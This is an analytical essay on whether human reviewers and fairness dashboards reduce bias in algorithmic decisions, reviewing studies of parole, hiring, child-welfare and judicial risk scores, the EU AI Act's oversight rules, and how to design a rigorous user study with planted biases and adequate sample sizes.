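A chart beside each recommendation could show a pattern of bias that individual cases may hide. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested this on parole decisions and reports the most favourable results for decision review. Its 48 participants, all non-experts from the United States, made decisions without AI, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each feature contributed to it.

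To remove other sources of bias, the researchers adapted real COMPAS records so that each criminal history appeared equally often with each combination of sex and ethnicity, and the groups reoffended at the same rate. The AI's recommendations were also balanced, so following them would not favour any group.

On most measures, the gaps between the sexes and between ethnic groups were significantly smaller with the charts than in unaided decisions. The improvement over balanced advice alone was marginal, according to the paper. Accuracy stayed at about 60 percent throughout.

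However, participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition, and this alone could produce much of the improvement. Someone who decides eight cases judges four men and four women. If they are right about three of the men and two of the women, their accuracy gap is 25 percentage points, even if the difference is due to luck. With 32 cases, one lucky guess changes the gap much less. The researchers recorded the size of each participant's gap and ignored its direction, so chance gaps in favour of men and of women did not cancel out in the average.

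The last row of the table below gives the average gap to expect from unbiased participants who are right 60 percent of the time about everyone.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap between sexes | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy gap between ethnic groups | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

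In all three conditions, the measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same pace as chance gaps would. The same is true of the gap in how often participants denied parole to each ethnic group, which averaged 27, 19 and 14 points, compared with 27, 20 and 14 if they had decided by tossing a coin.

The paper reports that, in a simulation run before the study, the extra variability from unequal numbers of decisions was not significant. That is hard to reconcile with these figures. The charts may have made participants fairer, but the published gaps do not show that they did, or that participants were biased to begin with. Chance would also explain why the gap between the sexes shrank about as much as the ethnic gap, although the charts covered only ethnicity and nobody had told participants that the AI might discriminate by sex.

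The charts also did better on the PPV of a denial, the share of denied candidates who went on to reoffend. This averaged 45 percent in unaided decisions, 53 percent with advice and 63 percent with the chart. The rise too may partly reflect the small number of unaided decisions. Half of the candidates reoffended, so a group that is right 60 percent of the time overall must be right in more than half of its combined denials. The 45 percent average probably means that some participants denied parole to so few of the eight candidates that their individual figures were very low or impossible to calculate properly.

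The charts did not significantly reduce reliance on the AI. Participants agreed with its recommendation 59 percent of the time without the chart and 57 percent with it. The advice was right exactly half the time, so a person who ignored it would have agreed with it in about 50 percent of cases. Participants therefore gave some weight to advice that contained no information. They correctly identified the amount of bias in the chart 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent. Usability ratings fell from 73 out of 100 without the chart to 65 with it.

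The researchers generated the charts with random numbers and showed high and low bias equally often with each kind of recommendation, so a chart showing high bias was no more likely to accompany a wrong recommendation than a right one. This kept the comparison controlled, but it meant there was no real model whose bias participants could correct. Participants who responded to high-bias charts by overruling the AI more often would have lowered their c, but they had no way to raise their d′ under this design.

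## Evidence from workplaces and deployed systems

Experimenters can invent applicants, plant a bias and decide at random who sees an AI's advice. Employers and public agencies rarely do any of this, so their records often leave it unclear why a gap between groups changed. But the records do show how people behave in real jobs over months or years.

If people who use a model produce a smaller disparity than the model would alone, their review is removing some of its bias. But the same people might have produced an equally small disparity without the model, so the result doesn't show that introducing the model made decisions fairer.

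### Recruiters and an AI's list of candidates

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 23 suitable people. Since 2023, an AI has first given the recruiter a list of 100 candidates. The recruiter can pick people from the list and then search for more, or skip the list and search by hand.

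The fairness measure divides the share of women contacted by the share of men contacted. Kaya and Bogers call it conditional demographic parity, which normally compares only qualified people. But their main analysis counts everyone with an available CV as qualified, so the measure simply compares acceptance rates, like the DPR. They pooled all vacancies in each month and averaged the monthly ratios over 27 months.

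In the table, the AI's top picks are its highest-ranked candidates, up to the number the recruiter actually contacted for that vacancy.

| | Vacancies | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top picks, all vacancies | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| AI's top picks, where recruiters used the list | 37,070 | 0.710 |
| Recruiters' choices from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Manual search after using the list | 37,070 | 0.876 |
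| Combined process (list and search) | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| Manual search alone | 21,695 | 0.813 |

By this measure, review made the AI's recommendations fairer, raising the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791. Picking at random from the lists of 100 would have given a ratio of about 0.66, so random choices by recruiters do not explain the increase. The ratios before and after review cover the same vacancies but weight them differently, because a recruiter could take many people from one list and none from another.

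It is not obvious how the recruiters did this, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and genders from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may aim for a diverse shortlist, consciously or not, but people can't easily balance a characteristic they can't see, even if a CV sometimes hints at it. Kaya and Bogers also suspect that the AI learned its bias from years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Recruiters who no longer see them could undo part of that bias by judging what is in each CV.

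The combined process had a ratio of 0.854, compared with 0.813 for manual search alone. Kaya and Bogers give the difference as 0.063, but their averages differ by 0.041. This comparison is also less reliable because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. If they tended to skip it for construction jobs, where most candidates are men, manual search would score worse however the recruiters searched.

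The AI produced a list for every vacancy, including those where the recruiter skipped it, and these lists suggest that the two sets of vacancies differed. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 overall, which implies about 0.68 for the skipped vacancies. The AI's top picks were therefore already about 0.03 closer to parity on the vacancies that went through the combined process, before any recruiter had made a choice. On the full lists of 100, the same calculation gives a difference of nearly 0.05. The mix of vacancies could explain most or all of the combined process's advantage.

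Manual searches done after looking at the AI's list scored best, at 0.876. Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the recommendations may have improved the later searches, but the result may also reflect which candidates had not yet been contacted. Suppose 30 men and 30 women suit a vacancy, and the recruiter contacts 12 of the men and 8 of the women from the AI's list. That leaves 18 men and 22 women, so an even-handed search would then find more women than men.

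The pooled ratio also doesn't show how much occupations differ. Among people whose CVs fit the category, recruiters contacted women at 3.19 times the rate of men in hairdressing and personal care, 1.39 times in executive management and 0.37 times in telecommunications. Men had the higher rate in 85 percent of the 87 categories. Jobindex does not know whom the employers eventually hired.

### Child protection workers and risk scores

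In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reported families to investigate. In 2022 a research team reported that workers reduced the racial disparity the tool would have produced alone. The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated their calculations (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*). The table gives the corrected investigation rates for cases in which workers had a choice.

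| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' gap was less than half of what the tool alone would have produced, but almost the same as before the tool arrived. The workers therefore seem to have kept the tool from widening the gap, but the records do not show that the workers and the tool together narrowed it much.

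The figure for the tool alone assumes that every child it labels high-risk would be investigated. That would be 58 percent of all the children, more than the workers investigated. A stricter rule could cover only children with the tool's "mandatory" label, which applied to 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. The gap would then be 11.7 percentage points, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher would fall from 0.74 to 0.64. The workers' ratio was 0.86, so they did better than either rule, but how much better depends on the rule and the measure. The analysis also used scores that were later corrected for a technical glitch, so they may differ from those the workers saw.

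In the original data, the tool alone seemed more accurate than the workers (51.0 percent against 46.5), but in the corrected data it seemed less accurate (48.4 percent against 50.4). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Accuracy is also hard to measure here because the decision to investigate can affect the outcomes the tool is meant to predict.

A randomised trial in a Colorado county provides firmer evidence of what a tool adds. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose families had been reported to the child protection agency. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Children in those households later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries,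 a result just short of statistical significance. A broader index of harm showed a statistically significant improvement. The teams did not investigate more families overall.

Without the score, teams investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. Access to the score lowered the rate for Black children by about 13 points. But the trial included only 170 Black children, about 85 in each group. Even if none of them were siblings, the drop would have a standard error of nearly eight points, so it could be due to chance.

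Having the score made the teams better at picking out children who were at risk for reasons the score did not reflect, but it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. The score summarised a family's past contact with the agency and left out the new allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore have a low score, even though state law required an investigation. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score talked more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family.

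The law ruled out a trial of the algorithm alone, so Grimon and Mills calculated what would happen if the county investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Under that rule, the county would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children considerably more often than it did when workers decided without the score. The estimated gaps were smallest when workers decided with the score, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

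### Judges and risk scores

Judges' discretion has a worse record on race. In 2011 Kentucky became one of the first US states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions (The Intercept, 2020). The state's formula adds points for facts such as a pending case or a missed court date. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high (McKay, *Who decides*, 2025). From June 2011, the law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who could then leave jail without paying.

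*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) measured the effect by comparing these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Before the law, about 31 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants received no money bail. The share rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Increases of that size would bring the shares to about 49 and 39 percent and lower the DPR from 0.96 to 0.80, even though judges became more lenient towards both groups.

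If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the unequal response came from differences between judges, because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. A statewide gap can arise this way even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, so examining one judge's decisions would not reveal it.

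The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously done in only about 80 percent of cases. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), accounts for this and estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent, compared with 50 percent in the 2024 version. The 2024 figures by race do not separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the requirement.

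In Virginia, courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities in sentencing statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant with the same score.

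Virginia's judges did use their discretion to limit a different disparity, the one between young and older defendants. Young defendants have higher risk scores, and following the recommendations strictly would have raised their chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was four points. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so judges had their own reason to resist the score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise conclude in the published version of the study that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest other objectives.

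### Why discretion narrows some gaps and widens others

These workplaces differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. One plausible explanation is that reviewers had information the model lacked. Colorado's workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not reflect. But Kentucky's judges also heard about the alleged offence, which the score did not account for in any detail, and the racial gap still widened. Extra information gives reviewers a chance to correct a model, but they may use it in ways that help one group more than another.

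Incentives may matter more for judges than for recruiters, who risk far less when they contact an unsuitable candidate. McKay points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released defendant commits a crime or misses a court date, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation protects judges by shifting some of the blame for a bad outcome to the legislature. Judges in more racially mixed places may feel less protected, which would explain why they responded less, but the study does not test this directly.

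In *Overriding (In)justice*, an ethnographic study of pretrial officers, Riley (2024) attributes the officers' overrides of risk assessments to personal, professional and organisational pressures. Riley concludes that such tools are unlikely to guarantee racial or economic equity.

The evidence on workload is more tentative. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratio varied from month to month, but they did not test it. In the combined process, the ratio rose from 0.734 among candidates whose summaries recruiters saw to 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. Closer scrutiny may have caused the rise, but recruiters could also have used different criteria at each step.

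Colorado's teams discussed each family until they agreed, whereas Kentucky's judges decided bail alone, usually within minutes. Grimon and Mills found that some measures of equity improved more in larger teams, although the county did not assign team sizes at random.

### Who can see a disparity and change the model

The recruiters, child protection workers and judges in these studies could depart from a model's advice but could not change the model. Jobindex did not retrain its AI during the 27 months, so recruiters had to correct the same imbalance in one vacancy after another.

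People who build models may never see a disparity. Narayanan's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2025), examined eight tools that automate model building, including DataRobot, Dataiku and PyCaret. Such tools let a human resources employee with little data science training build a model that screens applicants. Narayanan tested them on hiring data and simulated the steps such a user would take to find and correct bias.

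Very few of the tools had dashboards showing group measures such as the difference in acceptance rates. Users of the code-based tools often had to program these comparisons themselves or add another library. Most tools gave users no meaningful way to adjust fairness settings, and few monitored bias after deployment. Someone who accepts the defaults could choose a model on its overall performance without learning how it treats women.

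This was an audit of software, not a study of users at work. It shows what the tools make easy or difficult, but companies may run separate checks with a toolkit such as Fairlearn. Narayanan also notes that some leading platforms, including DataRobot and Dataiku, have begun to add bias detection and audit trails.

A dashboard needs data on the protected attribute. Jobindex stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. To measure the disparity, Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. They based the method on about 600,000 records in which people had stated their gender. In tests, it labeled 94.5 percent of people and was almost always right about those it labeled. First names would reveal much less about a disability. In the Colorado trial, the agency's records lacked the ethnicity of 34 percent of the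 children.

Hiding gender from recruiters can stop them from favouring men directly, but the people who adjust the model need that information. An employer could do both by storing gender separately and giving access only to the people who audit the model.

A person who finds a gap may also lack the authority to act on it. In Kentucky, the legislature decided which risk levels came with a recommendation of no money bail. In Colorado, the tool's developers and local agencies agreed on its features, and the workers who used the score could not alter it. A worker who noticed a pattern of unfair scores would have had to persuade someone else to change the model.

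### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act also divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems, which include hiring systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

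Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff and depends partly on their motivation and working conditions. A software company can display a warning but cannot control how many applications a recruiter has to review in an hour. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning made no detectable difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

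Enforcement will also be difficult, because a regulator may need to know what the right decision would have been to prove that an overseer relied too heavily on a system, and for many decisions nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. They also point out that the Act does not specify which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. An employer could therefore teach its recruiters about automation bias and still have no agreed limit on the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates.

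## What a user study would have to show

An employer that wants its staff to remove bias from a hiring model needs to know how often people like them succeed and whether the display they use affects their success. Existing studies answer this only partly, and many leave the model unchanged. For example, *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2020) tested DiscriLens, a tool for finding groups that a model discriminates against. *FairVizARD* (2025) tested a tool for judging whether ride-sharing software is fair to passengers, drivers and the company. Participants in both studies analysed a display but did not have to repair anything.

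| Study | Role | Operator and sample | Comparator | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Adjusts model | One user, in a demonstration | Randomly chosen cases | Accuracy for men and women |
| Ghai and Mueller, demonstration | Adjusts data | The researchers | Deleting the protected attribute | Gaps, accuracy, data distortion |
| Ghai and Mueller, user study | Adjusts data | 10 students and engineers | Simulated algorithm | Ratings |
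| Nakao and colleagues | Adjusts model | 388 participants | Original model | Ratio of acceptance rates |
| Taka and colleagues | Adjusts model | 58 and 66 people, mostly lay | Original model | Fairness measures, accuracy |
| Behzad and colleagues | Adjusts data | 20 volunteers in groups of five | Original data | Fairness, accuracy, agreement, ratings |
| Harrison and colleagues | Builds model | 51 data scientists | No notifications, or only at the end | Modelling choices, gaps in F1 score |
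| Dong and colleagues | Builds model | 12 data scientists | Ordinary notebook, or a story about bias | Fairness, accuracy, effort |
| Shrestha | Adjusts ranking | 200 online participants | Same tool without fairness features | Rank parity, agreement with teachers |
| Ahn and Lin | Inspects and adjusts | 20 people, mostly graduate students | What-If Tool | Correct answers, ratings |
| *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* | Inspects model | 16 postgraduates | Diagram of overlapping sets, with a table | Answers to analysis questions |
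| *FairVizARD* | Inspects algorithms | 18 participants | Dashboard of numbers | Fairness rankings, with reasons |
| Verheyden and colleagues | Inspects model | 35 HR employees, 35 job seekers | None | Worst-off group, understanding, workload |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Inspects model | 200 people, half with experience | No explanation; a normal model | Willingness to recommend the model |
| Wilson and colleagues | Reviews decisions | 528 online participants | No advice, or balanced advice | Candidates chosen |
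| Gaudeul and colleagues | Reviews decisions | 1,411 professionals | No AI, or a "fair" AI | Applicants chosen |
| Grimon and Mills | Reviews decisions | Child protection teams, 4,681 children | No risk score | Harm to children, investigation rates |

Harrison and colleagues came closest to a full test of model adjustment. But none of the experiments on it compared participants with a working algorithm given the same data and goal, or counted how often people "corrected" a model that had nothing wrong with it.

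### A task with a known answer

In a better study, each participant would adjust two hiring models, one with a planted bias and one without, in random order and without knowing which was which. The researchers could start from real job applications and shuffle the column that records sex. Sex would then be unrelated to anything else in the records, so a model trained on them would treat men and women alike, apart from chance differences.

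The researchers could plant a bias by removing most of the qualified women from the training data or by relabeling some qualified women as unqualified. Either way, a chart would show the model rejecting more women. Each participant would get one of the two biases at random. A participant who always adds more women's records could fix the shortage but not the wrong labels.

Planting the bias also keeps biased labels from distorting the EOD, because the researchers would still have the original labels and could test every adjusted model against them.

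The study includes an unbiased model to measure how often participants see bias that isn't there. In a few hundred records, even this model will show some gap between groups by chance, and a careful participant should leave it unchanged or ask for more data. Suppose 80 percent of people with the display change the biased model and 75 percent change the unbiased one. If the study included only the biased model, the display would seem to help most people detect bias, when it mainly encouraged them to make changes.

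### Comparison groups

The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of three versions of the same software:

- No display: participants can edit the data, labels, features and thresholds, but they see only the model's overall accuracy.
- Static report: participants also get a one-page table of the original model's acceptance and error rates for each group. The table does not change as they work.
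- Interactive display: participants see the same measures in charts that update after every edit.

Everyone would get the same editing controls and the same instruction to make the model fair to men and women. Dong and colleagues' experiment suggests that a reminder about fairness can change how people work, so the group without a display needs the reminder too. The static report would show how much the information helps, and the interactive display would show whether updating it helps further. If the two did equally well, the employer could use a printed table and save money.

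An automated mitigation method would form a fourth arm. It would get the same records and the same objective, such as bringing the EOD as close to 0 as possible without losing more than two points of accuracy. It needs no participants, so the researchers could run it on every set of records that a participant received. If people only matched the algorithm, reducing disparity would not be a reason to consult them, though there might be other good reasons. People have their best chance of doing better on the wrong labels, because an algorithm that treats the labels as correct can't detect the errors. A fair test of this would give participants some background, such as who rated the applicants and how.

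A user study may benefit from a placebo condition. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, asked three professional fraud analysts to review online purchases, with 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. In some conditions the analysts saw a model's risk score and the features that had contributed most to it. In two placebo conditions they saw features picked at random or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address. The real explanations led to no better decisions than the placebos. A fairness study could show some participants charts from a different model. If they did as well as participants who saw the real charts, the content of the charts would not explain any benefit.

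### What to measure

The main outcome should be the change in one gap, such as the EOD, on held-out data. The researchers should also measure gaps that participants never saw. If the charts show the EOD for sex and for age, the final test could add the AOD, the PPV and the results for older women. This would show whether participants had made the model fairer or had only reduced the gaps shown in the charts.

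A user study should report accuracy for each group and each kind of mistake. When Amarasinghe and colleagues gave the fraud analysts a risk score, the analysts' accuracy rose from 76.6 to 82.2 percent, but the revenue lost through wrong decisions fell only from 9.5 to 8.9 percent of the possible total, a change that was not significant. The analysts blocked fewer legitimate purchases but missed about as much fraud as before, and missed fraud costs the merchant more than a blocked purchase does.

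An average can also hide participants who widen the gap. Suppose participants narrow it by three percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of six points. If the results are normally distributed, about 31 percent of participants widen the gap. An employer with only one reviewer needs to know that percentage. Even with 64 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for it would run from about 20 to 42 percent.

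A test of understanding helps explain failures, since someone who misread the chart needs different help from someone who read it correctly but chose the wrong remedy. Verheyden and colleagues found no validated test of how well people understand fairness metrics, so they wrote their own. Most of their questions were open-ended, because people can recognise or guess the right option on a multiple-choice test. Participants should take the test after they finish adjusting the models, so the questions don't give them hints.

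The researchers should also record how long people take. The fraud analysts averaged 51 seconds per purchase with the risk score alone and between 58 and 67 seconds with real explanations. If a display slows people down, the study has to show that it improves results enough to justify the extra time.

A study of decision review would need a different task. The researchers would plant unfair recommendations among fair ones and measure how often reviewers overruled each kind. Each reviewer would need the same number of cases, because chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Reviewers should also have the choices they have at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues let analysts pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, an option an earlier experiment on the same task left out.

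### Why ratings and proxy tasks are not enough

A proxy task is a simpler task that researchers use in place of the one they care about. For example, naming the worst-off group on a chart is a proxy for making a model fairer. They also use ratings of trust or ease, which are quick to collect.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They simulated an AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a certain percentage and was wrong about a quarter of the time. Its answers came with an explanation, either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

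In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. Most preferred the photographs (62 percent) and said they trusted the AI more with them (58 percent). In the real task, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. Of the 65 who saw explanations, most preferred the ingredient lists (63 percent) and trusted the AI more with those (65 percent), so the proxy task did not predict which explanation people would prefer. The lists also helped people less when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people gave the right answer 48 percent of the time with lists and 63 percent with photographs. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

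They suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can ignore it when they make their own decision. Thinking aloud may also make people study the explanation. When 11 people did the real task while describing their reasoning, eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the proxy task. The group was small, but the result is a good reason to keep think-aloud sessions separate from the main trial.

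Choosing explanations for meals is very different from reducing bias, but other research has found similar results. In a study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the risk score alone and 36 percent with one type of explanation, but their decisions did not improve. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

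Ratings of fairness tools have the same weakness. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, 28 people named the page explaining the metrics as one of the most helpful parts of the dashboard. They averaged 45.0 percent on the test of understanding, compared with 45.3 percent for everyone else. Behzad and colleagues asked players whether their activities had led to a fairer system, and the average answer was 3.7 out of 5. The players had not seen the parity or accuracy measurements that would have helped them judge.

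Researchers should still collect ratings, because people may refuse to use a tool they find exhausting even if it works well.

### How many participants

The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement that would matter and on how much people's results vary. Suppose the researchers want to detect a three-point difference between two arms in how much the gap shrinks, and individual results have a standard deviation of six points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of people in each arm is:

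n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 36 / 9 ≈ 63

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. Because the researchers have to estimate σ from the data, the answer rises slightly to 64 people per arm, or 192 for the three versions of the software. If they also correct for making three comparisons, they need about 86 per arm. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which here is 1.2 points, takes about 394 people per arm.

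A study with 17 people per arm, roughly the size of Harrison and colleagues' groups, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about six points, but could easily miss a smaller benefit.

A study needs fewer participants if each person uses both displays. If a person's two results correlate at 0.5, about 34 people could replace the 128 needed for two separate groups. But *FairVizARD* points out that people already know the data when they reach the second tool. Separate groups are safer for this study, because someone who has seen a chart of acceptance rates by sex will know to look for a gap between men and women after the chart is gone.

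The standard deviation of six points is a guess, and a small pilot would not estimate it precisely. If a pilot with ten people found a standard deviation of six, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4.1 to 11, and the study could need anywhere from about 31 to about 210 people per arm. The sample size could also be miscalculated. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a comparison of two tools with eight students, after a calculation had suggested that five would be enough. A corrected calculation later showed that the study needed more than eight.

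A larger test set can reduce the number of participants a study needs, and extra test records are usually cheaper than extra participants. Suppose participants' true results have a standard deviation of four points, and a small test set adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The combined standard deviation is √(4² + 4.5²), or about six. If a larger test set cut the errors' standard deviation to one point, the study would need about 31 people per arm instead of 64.

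Small samples also provide little evidence of reliability. If all ten users of a tool succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26 percent, because at that rate ten users would all succeed about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To lower this upper limit to 5 percent, a study would need 59 users who all succeed.

### Participants, stakes and preregistration

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that a convincing evaluation needs a real task, real data, real users and sound statistics. Their results show how much these choices can matter. In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, which used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, the risk score made analysts less accurate and explanations recovered much of the loss. When Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual fraud rate of 15 percent, among other changes, the score made analysts more accurate and the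 explanations added nothing.

A tool for professionals should be tested on professionals. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) recruited people who had dealt with fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. This rule is sensible because such people understand the problem but have no advantage from past use of the software. They are also hard to find, and only 11 completed the study. A tool for the public should be tested on lay people. In either case, the tool's builders should not take part, and the data should not come from a benchmark whose biases are well known.

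Online participants may use a chatbot to do the work. Verheyden and colleagues tracked how often people left the page and quickly came back, as a rough sign of this. Supervised sessions would protect against this better.

Participants also need a reason to care about the result. Verheyden and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' judgements had no consequences. Researchers can't let bad edits harm real applicants, but they can pay bonuses for good results. The bonus should depend on both models' results on held-out data, because a bonus for closing the gap on the screen would reward people for fitting the model to the display.

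Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publish their main outcome, their analysis, their rules for excluding participants and the size of change that counts as making matters worse. Fairness can be measured in many ways, which makes it easy to find a favourable result after the fact. In study 1, Taka and colleagues calculated 18 measures of accuracy and fairness for each of three pooled models. For the individual models, they then focused on the DPR, EOD and AOD because those had already shown good results. That is reasonable in exploratory work, but a trial that tests whether a tool works has to name its measure in advance. Even three measures for each of three attributes make nine comparisons, any of which could look significant by chance.

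### Testing again after the data change

An adjusted model can become unfair again even if no one changes it. Suppose a participant lowers the threshold for women until the model accepts 60 percent of the applicants of each sex. The next year the employer advertises more widely, and only 50 percent of the women who apply score above that threshold. If the acceptance rate for men stays the same, the DPR falls from 1 to 0.83.

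The researchers should keep every adjusted model and test it again on records from a later year or another region. They could also invite participants back after a month, give them new records with a different gap, and see whether they notice it. Verheyden and colleagues call for long-term studies of this kind in real workplaces. Practice might make people better at finding bias, but it might also raise their confidence more than their understanding.

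### Slow trials and fast-changing tools

Tool builders could object that their software will be out of date by the time a study like this produces results. Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic experiments are expensive and may slow innovation. There are also many methods to test. For *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, Hashky and Ragan (2026) selected 100 papers that each proposed a way to address bias in AI, drawn from seven conferences between 2018 and 2024.

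Paying participants need not be the main obstacle. The students in the eight-person tool comparison each received $50 for about two hours. At that rate, paying 192 participants would cost $9,600. Professionals would cost more, and finding enough of them could take months, so the complaint about speed is fair.

Most designs would never need the full trial, however, because a simulation can rule out bad ones early. A program can stand in for the user and make every correct edit. If the gap remains even then, there is no point in recruiting people to make the edits. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) uses simulated users to evaluate explanations. Good simulation results justify only moving on to tests with people, since real users will make mistakes. Satriani and colleagues, for example, say they still need to test with human users after their simulation.

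Testing the display with a few people can reveal problems with it. When five people tried an early version of FairAware, its designers learned that users overlooked warnings about small groups and misunderstood how one metric was calculated. They fixed these problems before testing the dashboard with 70 people.

Next, ten people could try to repair a model with a planted bias. If the tool worked for 80 percent of users, the chance of five or fewer successes would be only about 3 percent, so a team that saw so few could redesign the tool without waiting for a larger study. If all ten people succeeded, a full trial would be justified and still necessary.

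Even the small studies should measure the gap on held-out data. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that if a team only asked ten people which version they preferred, it could discard the better one. The full trial can then test a feature that many tools share, such as charts that update after every edit, so that its findings stay useful when any one product changes.
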